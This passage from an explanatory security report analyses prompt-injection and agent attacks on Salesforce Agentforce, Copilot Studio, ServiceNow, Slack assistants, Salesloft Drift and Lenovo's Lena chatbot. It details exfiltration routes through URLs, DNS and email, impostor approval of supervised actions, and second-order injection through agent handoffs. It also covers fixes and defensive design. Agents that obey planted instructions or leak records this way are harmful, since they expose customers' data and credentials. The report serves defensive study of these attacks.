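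ForcedLeak sent the data out in a web address. When a program requests an address, the server receives all of it, including any customer data that the agent has added to the end. Salesforce restricted such requests to a list of trusted sites, but the list included a domain whose registration had expired, as Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains. Anyone could register the domain again and collect the data.

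Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and it affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its severity score was initially 9.1 out of 10 and later 9.4 (Hackread, *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*). Noma's write-up of 25 September, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum in *ForcedLeak*, also gives 9.4.

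Salesforce took back control of the expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. From 8 September, it also required an administrator to approve any external address that an agent generates or calls, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, that patches now stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

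Zenity had also used a similar public form, for support requests, to make Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant for employees, change records instead of copying them. When a sales representative asked about open cases, Einstein followed instructions planted in a support request and replaced every contact's email address with one the attacker had chosen. Bargury's newsletter describes this as a way to route a company's customer mail through the attacker's server. Rerouting mail could do more harm than a leak, because the attacker would also receive any password reset links or passcodes the company sends to those addresses.

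The attack worked only where a company had enabled a certain ready-made action. Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on it, and closed the report without giving a date for the fix.

### Where each leak could have been stopped

| | Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent | Tenable's booking agent | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | A replica in Copilot Studio with test records | Tenable's own agent in Copilot Studio with invented records | Agentforce, the product Salesforce's customers use |
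| Entry point | An email to an open inbox | A message to the agent | A public sales form, which the agent read later |
| Permission used | A stored Salesforce login (Zenity doesn't say whose) | Read and write access to all bookings | The agent's access to the CRM while it helped an employee |
| Way out for the data | An email to the attacker | The agent's own reply | A web address on a trusted domain |
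| Repair | Microsoft's fix, which Zenity believes is mainly a filter | None reported | Salesforce secured the domain and allowed only approved addresses |

None of the three tests took data from a real company's customers. Noma's test comes closest to a live attack because the flaw was in the product, not in an agent the researchers had configured. But Noma and Salesforce described what an attacker could have done, and neither reported a theft.

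How much the vendor can do to prevent leaks depends largely on how the data leaves. Salesforce could restrict web addresses for all its customers, since few agents need to contact arbitrary websites. Restricting email is up to the builder, who knows whether the agent should write to colleagues, customers or both. Tenable's agent disclosed the card numbers in its ordinary reply, and no one can block such replies without making the agent useless. The only remedy in that case is to prevent the agent from reading other people's bookings.

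### The same platforms in 2026

Researchers later got data out of both Copilot Studio and Agentforce again. In April 2026, CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* reported two findings by the firm Capsule Security. In the first, called ShareLeak, an attacker put instructions in the comments field of a SharePoint form. A Copilot Studio agent followed them, took names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists, and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the activity as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data.

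Microsoft patched this flaw too. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a score of 7.5, which assumes that the attacker can read data but not change it, and records no known exploitation. According to Claw Times, which summarises a VentureBeat report, Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January, but the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. CSO Online doesn't mention a failed patch. Claw Times may have misunderstood the finding about the safety mechanisms, which could date from before the patch, so its claim that the patch fell short needs better evidence.

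ShareLeak supports Zenity's prediction that prompt injection would remain possible in Copilot Studio after the April 2025 fix. It doesn't confirm Zenity's guess about how the fix works, because the injected text arrived through a form and wasn't a reworded version of Zenity's emails.

Capsule's other finding, PipeLeak, also began with a public Salesforce lead form, as ForcedLeak had. The agent sent the records by email, which a list of approved web addresses doesn't cover, and a single form entry was enough to extract many leads at once. Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the email exfiltration "configuration-specific", because companies could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. That objection is fair for an agent that sends hundreds of routine emails, but a company could avoid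 most of the work by requiring approval only for emails to recipients outside the company.

According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), both companies patched the flaws. Claw Times reports that Salesforce also made human confirmation the default for agent actions that use email.

The list of approved addresses failed as well. In September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack on Agentforce through the Web-to-Lead form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes the attack, which used the domain name system (DNS). Computers consult DNS to find the server behind a web address, and a lookup for a name in the attacker's domain normally reaches a server the attacker controls. If the agent has put customer data into the name, the attacker receives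 the data even if no page loads. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

In about a year, researchers used the same public form to get data out of Agentforce through web addresses, email and DNS lookups. Salesforce's known fixes dealt with each method after someone had found it, but the agent could still search other customers' records while reading a stranger's text. Zenity told the agent to retrieve company names and deal sizes, but says it could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach. Few agents need the whole database to summarise a new lead. If the tool could return only that lead, the agent could send the attacker only what he had typed into the form.

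## IT helpdesk agents at ServiceNow's customers and in workplace chat

The agents built with Copilot Studio and Agentforce mostly had access to customer records. An agent on a company's internal IT helpdesk may also be able to create accounts, assign roles and reset passwords, which gives it power over the company's other systems. An attacker who gets it to create an administrator account can then log in as an administrator and no longer needs the agent.

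Helpdesk tickets are also useful to an attacker. Employees describe what is broken and technicians record how they fixed it, so the tickets show which remote-access software the company runs, which servers lack an update and who approves requests for access. Some contain a temporary password that a technician forgot to delete. An attacker who quotes a real ticket number and names the technician who handled it will sound much more like an employee.

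The best-documented cases concern ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells protection for business software, found a way for an outsider to act as an administrator and a way for an ordinary employee to exploit an administrator's permissions. ServiceNow treated the first as a critical flaw and patched it within a week, but said the second was intended behaviour.

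### An email address as proof of identity

Before ServiceNow had agents built on language models, it had Virtual Agent, a scripted chatbot that matches each message to a prepared workflow, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can get help without opening ServiceNow.

ServiceNow has to identify both the program sending a message and the employee who wrote it. AppOmni explains that the program can identify itself with a fixed key, which works like a password. A feature called auto-linking then matches the Slack or Teams user to a ServiceNow account.

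When ServiceNow added language-model agents, it also shipped new connections that let other companies' agents exchange messages with them. Costello found two faults in these connections. Every ServiceNow customer had the same key, which never changed, so anyone who learned it could use it at any company where the connections were active. Auto-linking also required only an email address, which identifies an account but doesn't authenticate the person using it, since anyone who has corresponded with an employee knows their address.

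An outsider with the key and an administrator's email address could therefore hold a conversation as that administrator. Two-factor authentication and single sign-on didn't prevent this, because the conversation bypassed the login page. Costello named the attack BodySnatcher.

AppOmni considers the risk from these two faults alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could have written to support staff in an administrator's name and asked them to create an account for a supposed contractor. But the replies went to a preset web address that he didn't control, so he couldn't have answered any questions.

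The agents made the faults much more serious. Costello found an internal Virtual Agent workflow that starts AI agents, and he could call it through the same connection. An agent could run if it was active and the user had the necessary permissions, even in channels where the company had not deployed it. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that an agent could run only where it had been deployed.

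One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in any table of the database. ServiceNow stores users and their roles as records, so this agent could create an administrator. Posing as an existing administrator, Costello had it create a new user and give that user the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

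### Why human approval did not stop it

The tool that created the records was in supervised mode, in which a person must approve each action. The agent asked for approval in the conversation that Costello had started under the administrator's name. He couldn't see the request, so he waited eight to ten seconds, long enough for the agent to ask, and then sent his approval. He did the same when the agent needed approval to assign the role.

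Supervised mode can protect an administrator from a model's mistakes by letting her reject actions she didn't ask for, but not from an impostor who can approve actions in her name. Stopping the impostor would have required sending the approval request to her by another route, such as a notification on her registered phone.

In this attack, the model received a clear instruction from an apparent administrator and carried it out, as it would have done for the real one. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this. The failed identity check was an ordinary bug, since a web form with the same key and the same auto-linking would also have mistaken the outsider for an administrator. The agent added the ability to create almost any record on request, whereas the older chatbot could only follow its prepared workflows.

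MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record that ServiceNow filed for the flaw, classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges. That classification fits the example agent well but doesn't cover the missing identity check. AppOmni says that requiring a second factor at the linking step would have stopped the attack.

### The patch and the evidence of exploitation

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. The public record followed on 12 January 2026. It gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* also lists 9.8 under the older version 3. AppOmni gives these version numbers:

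| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

In ServiceNow's record, the affected range of Now Assist AI Agents starts at 5.0.26 instead of 5.0.24. AppOmni says that customers whose systems ServiceNow hosts needed to do nothing, but according to ServiceNow's advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, the October update went to "the majority of hosted instances". According to the public record, hosted customers with unusual configurations received updates separately, so a few of them may have had to install the fix themselves. Companies that run ServiceNow on their own servers had to install it themselves, and had about ten weeks to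 do so before the flaw became public.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the October patch, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. On 14 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also entered "none" under exploitation in the flaw's public record. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because an attacker would have acted under a real administrator's identity, and the logs could have made the attacker's changes look like the administrator's.

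AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date. The firm has a commercial interest in that claim because it launched AgentGuard, a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, in November 2025 (AppOmni, 2025). But ServiceNow itself rated the flaw 9.3, so the case for calling it critical doesn't depend on AppOmni. Nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers use the two affected applications, though AppOmni doesn't say how many had a vulnerable version.

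ServiceNow replaced the keys and removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built similar connections or equally powerful agents. It recommends requiring a second factor for linking accounts, and notes that this takes both a change to the setting and code in the linking script that performs the check. It also advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use. ServiceNow's management software flags agents idle for more than 90 days.

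### A ticket that recruits a more powerful agent

Costello also found an attack that requires no stolen key. In the test that AppOmni describes, he created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As this user, he filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that might read it. The agent was to fetch the text of another ticket, which the user had no permission to open, and copy it into the new one.

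An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it couldn't have carried out the instructions alone. But ServiceNow's agents can pass work to one another through a feature called agent discovery. When an agent can't finish a task, a program called the Orchestrator searches for another that can. In this case, the Orchestrator found an agent that could read and edit tickets, and that agent copied the confidential text. The user who had planted the instructions then opened their own ticket and read the text.

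AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the agent that reads the planted text gets a more powerful agent to act on it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

By default, the agents run with the permissions of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator, so the user's lack of permissions made no difference. Only the administrator could use these agents, but that did not help either, because the user only had to write something that the agents would later read.

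ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on during AppOmni's test. According to ServiceNow's *Configure security controls*, the protection detects injection attempts and "optionally" blocks them, but AppOmni doesn't say whether blocking was on. The test therefore shows that an administrator can enable the protection and still lose the data, but it may understate how well the protection works with blocking on. ServiceNow has since changed its models. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* for 2026 mention GPT-5.4 among the new defaults, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with the newer models.

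### Which settings matter

The table combines AppOmni's account with the defaults listed in ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* and its other documentation.

| Setting | Default | Effect on the ticket attack |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Agents deployed to the same assistant share a team | The reading agent can call the editing agent |
| Discoverability | On when a company publishes an agent | The Orchestrator can find the editing agent |
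| Identity | Permissions of whoever started the task | The agents can open what the administrator can open |
| Role filter | Optional | Without one, the agents have all the administrator's roles |
| Supervised mode | Set for each tool | The administrator sees the edit before it happens |
| Override that makes every tool autonomous | Off | If on, it removes that approval |
| Detector for runaway agents | Warns but doesn't stop anything | It looks for repeated runs on many records, so it would miss a single theft |

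Supervised mode is much more useful against this attack than it was against BodySnatcher. The approval request goes to the real administrator, who asked for one ticket to be categorised and would see an agent proposing to copy text from another. AppOmni says the attack succeeds only when the tools run autonomously. The protection depends on the administrator reading the request, and someone who approves hundreds of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

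A company can also separate agents into teams by task. The reading agent in the test would then have had no editing agent to call. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse the tools that remained in the team.

By default, the runaway detector gives a warning only after at least 25 records have each set off five runs within one observation window. That should catch agents stuck in a loop, but the theft in Costello's test involved only two tickets, too few to trigger a warning.

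### Whether it is a vulnerability

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* cites The Hacker News (2025) and says that the company won't make any other changes, but the Hacker News article mentions only the reply and the documentation update.

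ServiceNow has a reasonable case, since no part of the software malfunctioned and customers can change all the settings involved. Costello himself told The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. Agents also inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models they use, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out, so ServiceNow could not have removed the underlying weakness with a patch. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry on ServiceNow in a catalogue hosted by MIT, describes Costello's work as "risk research, not an incident report". It also found no independent security testing of ServiceNow's agents, so the absence of incidents in the entry is weak evidence that they are safe.

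The opposing argument is that the user read a ticket the company's access rules denied them, even though the administrator had done nothing unusual. According to AppOmni, agents often end up in the same team without anyone realising it, so it is hard to argue that customers chose this arrangement.

ServiceNow treated similar behaviour as a flaw in the Catalog Agent, which inherited every role of the session that started it, and repaired it. The ticket attack relied on the same inheritance, but ServiceNow responded to that attack with documentation. A ServiceNow employee who posts as MdKamranA wrote in *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian* that when an agent can act without approval, "each input becomes a potential attack vector".

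Agent discovery is a feature, and it would be odd to call every handoff between programs a vulnerability. Making agents discoverable and putting them on the same team by default is harder to defend, since ServiceNow could have kept discovery and still required administrators to choose which agents share a team. Classifying the problem as a vulnerability has practical consequences, because every customer is told to install an update when a flaw gets a CVE number, while a revised help page only helps customers who read it and change their settings.

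ServiceNow has since tightened other defaults. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, new installations block access to any agent without an explicit list of permitted users. Existing customers must opt in. The block wouldn't have stopped the ticket attack, because the administrator would have been on the list.

### Two assistants in Slack

Rodney Beede's DEF CON 34 poster, *Confused Deputies in Slack*, reports on a month-long test of two assistants that employees were already using. Saturday helped with IT and security questions, and DevBot helped software developers. Such assistants connect to email, Zoom, internal documents, and services such as Jira (for tracking work) and GitHub (for storing code). Beede works at Life360, but the poster's abstract doesn't identify the company whose assistants he tested or give success rates.

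The assistants used service accounts that had more permissions than the employees asking for help, which made the assistants confused deputies like Hardy's compiler. In AppOmni's ticket test, the agents instead used the permissions of the person who started the task but followed someone else's instructions.

Beede also found that in Slack threads with several people, the assistants mistakenly disclosed Gmail and Zoom data belonging to other employees. In a private chat, "my last meeting" can only refer to one person's calendar. In a thread, the model's input contains messages from several people, and perhaps data it fetched earlier for one of them. If the model chooses which mailbox to open, it can choose the wrong one even without an attacker. The software should identify the requester from Slack's record of who sent the message, and use only that person's connection to Gmail or Zoom.

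Even the right mailbox may be a problem, because everyone in the thread can read the reply. Let *T* be the people who can read the thread and *P*(*u*) the data that person *u* may see. A safe reply contains only data in

⋂ *P*(*u*), for all *u* in *T*

that is, data which every reader is allowed to see. If Ana asks about her own salary in a thread with five colleagues, the assistant should answer her privately. People can also join a Slack channel later and read old messages, so an answer that was safe when the assistant posted it may not stay safe.

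Another finding was that an assistant kept its access to GitHub after being disconnected. Employees can connect an assistant to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that gives the assistant an access token, which can be revoked, instead of the employee's password. Disconnecting the assistant should end its access. The abstract doesn't explain why it didn't. The assistant may have kept a token that was still valid, or it may have reached GitHub through a separate service account. Either way, an employee who noticed something suspicious and disconnected the assistant would have wrongly believed that this had solved the problem.

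Beede used prompt injection to make an assistant disclose part of a service account's credentials. With a complete set, an attacker could have used the account directly, bypassing any checks inside the assistant. A model can't disclose credentials it has never received, so the software that forwards its tool calls should add the credentials.

He also tricked an assistant into posting a phishing message to a Slack channel that all staff could read. Employees have good reason to trust a message from their company's IT assistant, unlike the strange emails they have learned to distrust. An assistant that answers individual questions rarely needs to write to the whole company, so its Slack permissions could exclude that channel.

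### One request under two permission schemes

ServiceNow has two settings for which roles an agent uses. By default, the agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the roles of whoever started it. It can instead run as an "AI user", which has its own fixed roles, like a service account, regardless of who is asking.

Suppose Ben, who works in sales, asks the helpdesk agent to show him the notes on a ticket about a new file server. The ticket belongs to the network team, and its notes contain a temporary password. Ben has permission to open only his own tickets, but the model doesn't detect the problem and calls the lookup tool.

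When the agent uses Ben's permissions, its tool call reaches the ticket system under his name, and the system refuses it because he can't open this ticket. The model therefore has no notes to show him, even though it made a poor decision.

Now suppose the agent uses a service account that can open every ticket, because it has to help every department. The same tool call arrives under the agent's name, the system finds that the agent may open the ticket, and Ben gets the password. Telling the model not to show people other people's tickets might prevent this most of the time, but a dependable safeguard has to check Ben's rights in the software before the notes reach the model.

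A list of who may use the agent doesn't help, since Ben is a legitimate user. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* warns customers that these lists control who can call an agent but don't limit what it does afterwards.

Using the requester's permissions is safer when Ben asks for himself, but it doesn't help when Ana asks, because she is the administrator in the table and can open every ticket.

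| What happens | Requester's permissions | Service account that can open every ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for the notes | The ticket system refuses | Ben gets the password |
| Ana has the agent process a ticket in which Ben has hidden the request | The agent can copy the password into Ben's ticket | The same |
| Ana asks for the notes in a thread that Ben can read | Ben sees the password | The same |

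The second row is AppOmni's attack. A role filter can help, by limiting the agent to roles that the person has and the agent's builder has also approved. If *R* is the set of Ana's roles, *W* the set approved for the workflow and *A* the set approved for the agent, the agent runs with

*R* ∩ *W* ∩ *A*

Each filter can only remove roles. If Ana has the role for managing users but the categorising agent's list doesn't include it, planted text can't make the agent create an account. The filter protects the password less well, because the categorising agent needs a role for reading tickets, and that role may cover the network team's ticket as well as Ben's. To prevent the leak, the lookup tool would have to return only the ticket Ana asked the agent to process.

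One agent with fixed roles can also undermine the filters on the others. ServiceNow doesn't apply role filters to an agent that runs as an "AI user", so an agent that calls it may be able to use roles that the caller's own filter removed. If the more powerful agent's list of permitted callers includes only those with an administrator's role, and the filter has removed that role from the categorising agent, the call should fail.

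Some agents have no human requester because a new ticket starts them automatically. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* says that these agents run in a system session with role filtering applied. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes a different arrangement for GitLab's automated workflows, a composite identity that combines a service account with a human user. If the software requires both to have a permission, the agent can't exceed the person's rights or the limits set for its own job.

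That requirement doesn't suit every helpdesk task, because employees often ask the helpdesk for things they have no permission to do themselves. If Ben asks the agent to unlock his account, the call will fail under his own permissions, since salespeople can't unlock accounts. ServiceNow cites this kind of task as the reason for having an "AI user". The agent needs a permission that Ben lacks, but only for Ben's account. The unlock tool could take the account from the identity Ben proved when he contacted the helpdesk, and have no field where the model could enter a different account.

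## Attacks on the software around chat agents at Salesloft and Lenovo

Most of the attacks described so far began with text the attacker wrote for an agent to read and ended with the agent calling a tool. In August 2025, thieves copied support records from hundreds of companies through a website chatbot called Drift, without needing to send it a message. The same month, researchers reported that Lenovo's support chatbot could expose a support worker's login just by writing an answer.

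### What an access token does

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for other companies' websites, used it to let visitors to its own site contact the company (Cloudflare, 2025). Salesloft, a maker of sales software, bought Drift in early 2024, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesloft Drift Breach Rolls Up Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and Others* (2025). Drift is more useful to a sales team if it can also access the company's customer database, which is often Salesforce.

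That connection relies on OAuth, the standard that also links workplace assistants to employees' accounts. It works roughly like this:

1. An administrator logs in to Salesforce, with a second factor if the company requires one, and approves Drift.
2. Salesforce issues Drift an access token, a long string of characters that stands for this approval, and usually a refresh token as well.
3. Drift sends the access token with every request, and Salesforce checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
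4. When the access token expires, Drift exchanges the refresh token for a new one, so nobody has to log in again.

Anyone who holds a valid token can use it, unless the company has added further restrictions. Two-factor authentication doesn't help, because the administrator already supplied the second factor in the first step. Misuse is also hard to notice. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that a malicious app with such a token can look like a trusted integration. This warning was about apps that criminals had talked employees into approving, but the resemblance is even closer when the token belongs to a genuine product.

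Drift had to keep its customers' tokens available at all times, so an attacker who got into its systems could take the tokens of many companies at once.

### From Salesloft's source code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers first got into the company's GitHub account, where it kept its code. Between March and June 2025 they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows there. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems.

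How the attackers entered the GitHub account remains unexplained. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that this was still unknown, and CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how they moved on from there either. Mandiant's final summary partly explains how they moved on. The attackers used personal access tokens, which let a program access GitHub without a password, to search for secrets, and they copied both code and secrets. One of those secrets may well have given them access to the AWS environment, but Salesloft hasn't confirmed this. The company has since stopped using personal access tokens to access its GitHub account.

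*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report by Google's threat intelligence group, dates the thefts from Salesforce databases to between 8 and 18 August. The group found no flaw in Salesforce itself. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

Salesloft at first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google found that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

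Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though later reports often drop "potentially". By early September, 22 companies, including several security firms, had confirmed that the thefts affected them. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives figures of about 760 Salesforce databases and 1.5 billion records, which come from the attackers. Cloudflare's "hundreds" of organisations is the safest description.

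Sophos (2025), another security company, also used Drift. Unlike Cloudflare, it had not connected Drift directly to Salesforce, and it says this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

### How the theft at Cloudflare unfolded

Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from its logs and published the times.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database with Drift's stolen credential |
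| 13–14 August | They study how Cloudflare stores and handles support cases, and how many queries the system allows |
| 16 August | They count the cases |
| 17 August | They copy the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes the connection |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

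The attackers spent more than four days preparing an export that took just over three minutes. Cloudflare recommends monitoring for large exports, which would have left almost no time to stop this one. Cloudflare had a better chance of stopping the attack at the first login, which came from a server that did not belong to Drift. Salesloft later told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of internet addresses. If Cloudflare had accepted Drift's credential only from those addresses, the attackers could not have used it from their own servers. They might still have sent their queries from inside Drift's cloud environment, if they had enough control over it.

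Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside connections every week. This limits how long a stolen token works, but the attackers needed less than a week, and a thief who is still inside the supplier's systems can take the replacement too. The connection also seems to have had more access than it needed, since a chatbot that passes on visitors' questions has little reason to export every support case. Limiting its permissions would have protected the old cases even from someone with a valid token.

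### Keys and passwords in old tickets

Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, including the text of support tickets, the attackers searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse data.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put such secrets in tickets, but customers sometimes do, for example by pasting in a log that happens to contain a key to explain a fault. The key stays in the ticket after staff have solved the problem, and it may still work.

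Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Customers' programs use these tokens to access its services. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. The true number of exposed secrets was probably higher, because Cloudflare built its scanners to find Cloudflare secrets. It could not cancel a customer's AWS key or database password, so it told customers to treat anything they had shared through the support system as compromised. The thieves did not get attachments, so a log sent as a file was safer than one pasted into the message.

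Cloudflare notified customers 16 days after the export, and in that time an attacker could have tried any key that still worked. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* said it was not yet clear whether the affected companies had reacted quickly enough.

The search Cloudflare ran after the theft would have been more useful before it. Its scanners looked for known patterns and unusually random strings. Many keys follow a fixed format, which makes them easy for thieves to find but also lets a company remove them as each ticket arrives. This filter would miss some secrets, such as a password a customer mentions in an ordinary sentence, but deleting old tickets would limit how many of those stay in the system.

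### One supplier after another

In November 2025, attackers used the same kind of supplier connection at Gainsight, which sells software for managing relationships with existing customers. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce databases. TechRadar reported that a member of the group ShinyHunters claimed they had broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift thefts. The claim is plausible because Gainsight was a victim of those thefts, but the only evidence for it is the attackers' word.

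A company can be exposed this way through a supplier it has never dealt with. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned members about Gainsight in its *Cybersecurity Alert*, including members connected to it through one of their vendors. Drift's customers have a similar problem because Salesloft added the chatbot companies Ada and 1mind to the firms that process data for its services, including Drift, in March and May 2026. A company that once assessed Drift's security now has two more suppliers to assess.

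Drift came back online on 16 September 2025, but Salesloft is now gradually retiring it and referring customers to 1mind, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). Salesloft presented the change as a move to more advanced technology and did not mention the thefts.

### Lenovo's chatbot and the support worker's browser

Lenovo's website has a support chatbot called Lena, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 when researchers at the news site Cybernews tested it. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), a single message made Lena write an answer that stole session cookies. Adversa AI's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Incident* (2025) dates the discovery to 22 July 2025.

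When a support worker logs in to a website, the server gives her browser a session cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with each later request. Like an access token, the cookie shows that she has already logged in, so a thief who copies it may not need her password or second factor. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists long-lived OAuth tokens and session cookies among the things attackers collect to get past standard defences.

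The attack was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a trusted web page and other people's browsers run it. The researchers got Lena to include web page code in an answer, and Lenovo's software saved the answer in the conversation history without removing the code. Any browser that opened the conversation then ran the code, which sent that browser's cookies to a server the researchers controlled. An attacker could get a support worker's cookies by asking to speak to a human, because the worker who took over would open the same conversation.

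At Lenovo, transferring a chat to support staff could load an attacker's code into a browser with access to the support system, even though companies often transfer difficult conversations as a precaution.

Cybernews showed that Lena would write the code, that the code ran when someone opened the conversation, and that session cookies reached an outside server. It also says that transferring the conversation to a support worker yields that worker's cookies, but it describes logging in with them only as something an attacker could do. TechRadar's *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot could be turned into a secret hacker* went further, saying the researchers were "essentially taking over their accounts".

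The other possible effects are inferences, some much more likely than others. An attacker with a working session could probably have read other customers' chats, including any passwords they had pasted in. Code in the page could also have recorded what the worker typed there, or redirected her to a fake login page. Cybernews adds that it may have been possible to run system commands and install backdoors, but says "We didn't attempt any of this." Browsers normally prevent web pages from running commands on the computer, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to do so.

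Lenovo acknowledged a cross-site scripting vulnerability, said it had taken corrective action, and thanked the researchers for letting it deploy a fix "without putting our customers at risk". According to CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot*, it is unclear whether anyone else had already exploited the flaw.

Several ordinary safeguards would have stopped the theft. Lenovo could have encoded Lena's answers so that browsers displayed any code in them as text. It could also have set a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a browser may load scripts and images. Finally, it could have marked its session cookies so that scripts in the page couldn't read them, which it had evidently not done for the cookies the researchers captured.

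### How much depended on a language model

The Drift thieves queried the databases directly, so the thefts did not depend on a language model. ForcedLeak, by contrast, needed an agent to follow planted instructions. A scheduling tool that held the same tokens as Drift would have exposed the same records. Microsoft (2026) describes a year of campaigns against trusted OAuth connections to business software in general. Language models may still make such thefts more common, because a support agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach, and each new connection adds another credential to store.

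BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* notes that cross-site scripting has existed for decades. An opinion piece, London Loves Tech's *Lenovo’s AI chatbot just opened the door to the next big cyberstorm* (2025), argues in response that the larger problem is that Lenovo's chatbot produces the harmful output itself when an attacker asks for it.

The flaw in the display was an ordinary one that a live chat without a model would also have had if it ran customers' messages as code. Programmers have long known to encode what customers type, but a company may take less care with its own chatbot's answers, especially if it wants them to include links and formatting. An attacker can then get code into the conversation as part of the company's reply. A model can also write code from a description, so a filter that looks for code in customers' messages may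 find nothing to block.

Cybernews recommends restricting the characters customers can type and cleaning the chatbot's answers. Restricting input is awkward for a computer maker, whose customers have good reason to paste in error messages full of symbols. Encoding all text when it is displayed avoids that problem and works the same way for text from customers, models and staff.

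## How often models give in to a deceptive caller

The incidents described so far don't show how often a deceptive caller can fool a model. Meta attributes the Instagram takeovers to a missing check, and most of De Ceukelaire's findings concerned the software around the model. Researchers measure the model itself with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In most of the benchmarks below, a second model plays the attacker, and a program records what the agent does. The usual measure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in the forbidden action or disclosure. Published rates range from below 1% to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the attacker, the tasks and the definition of success.

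### The SEA benchmark

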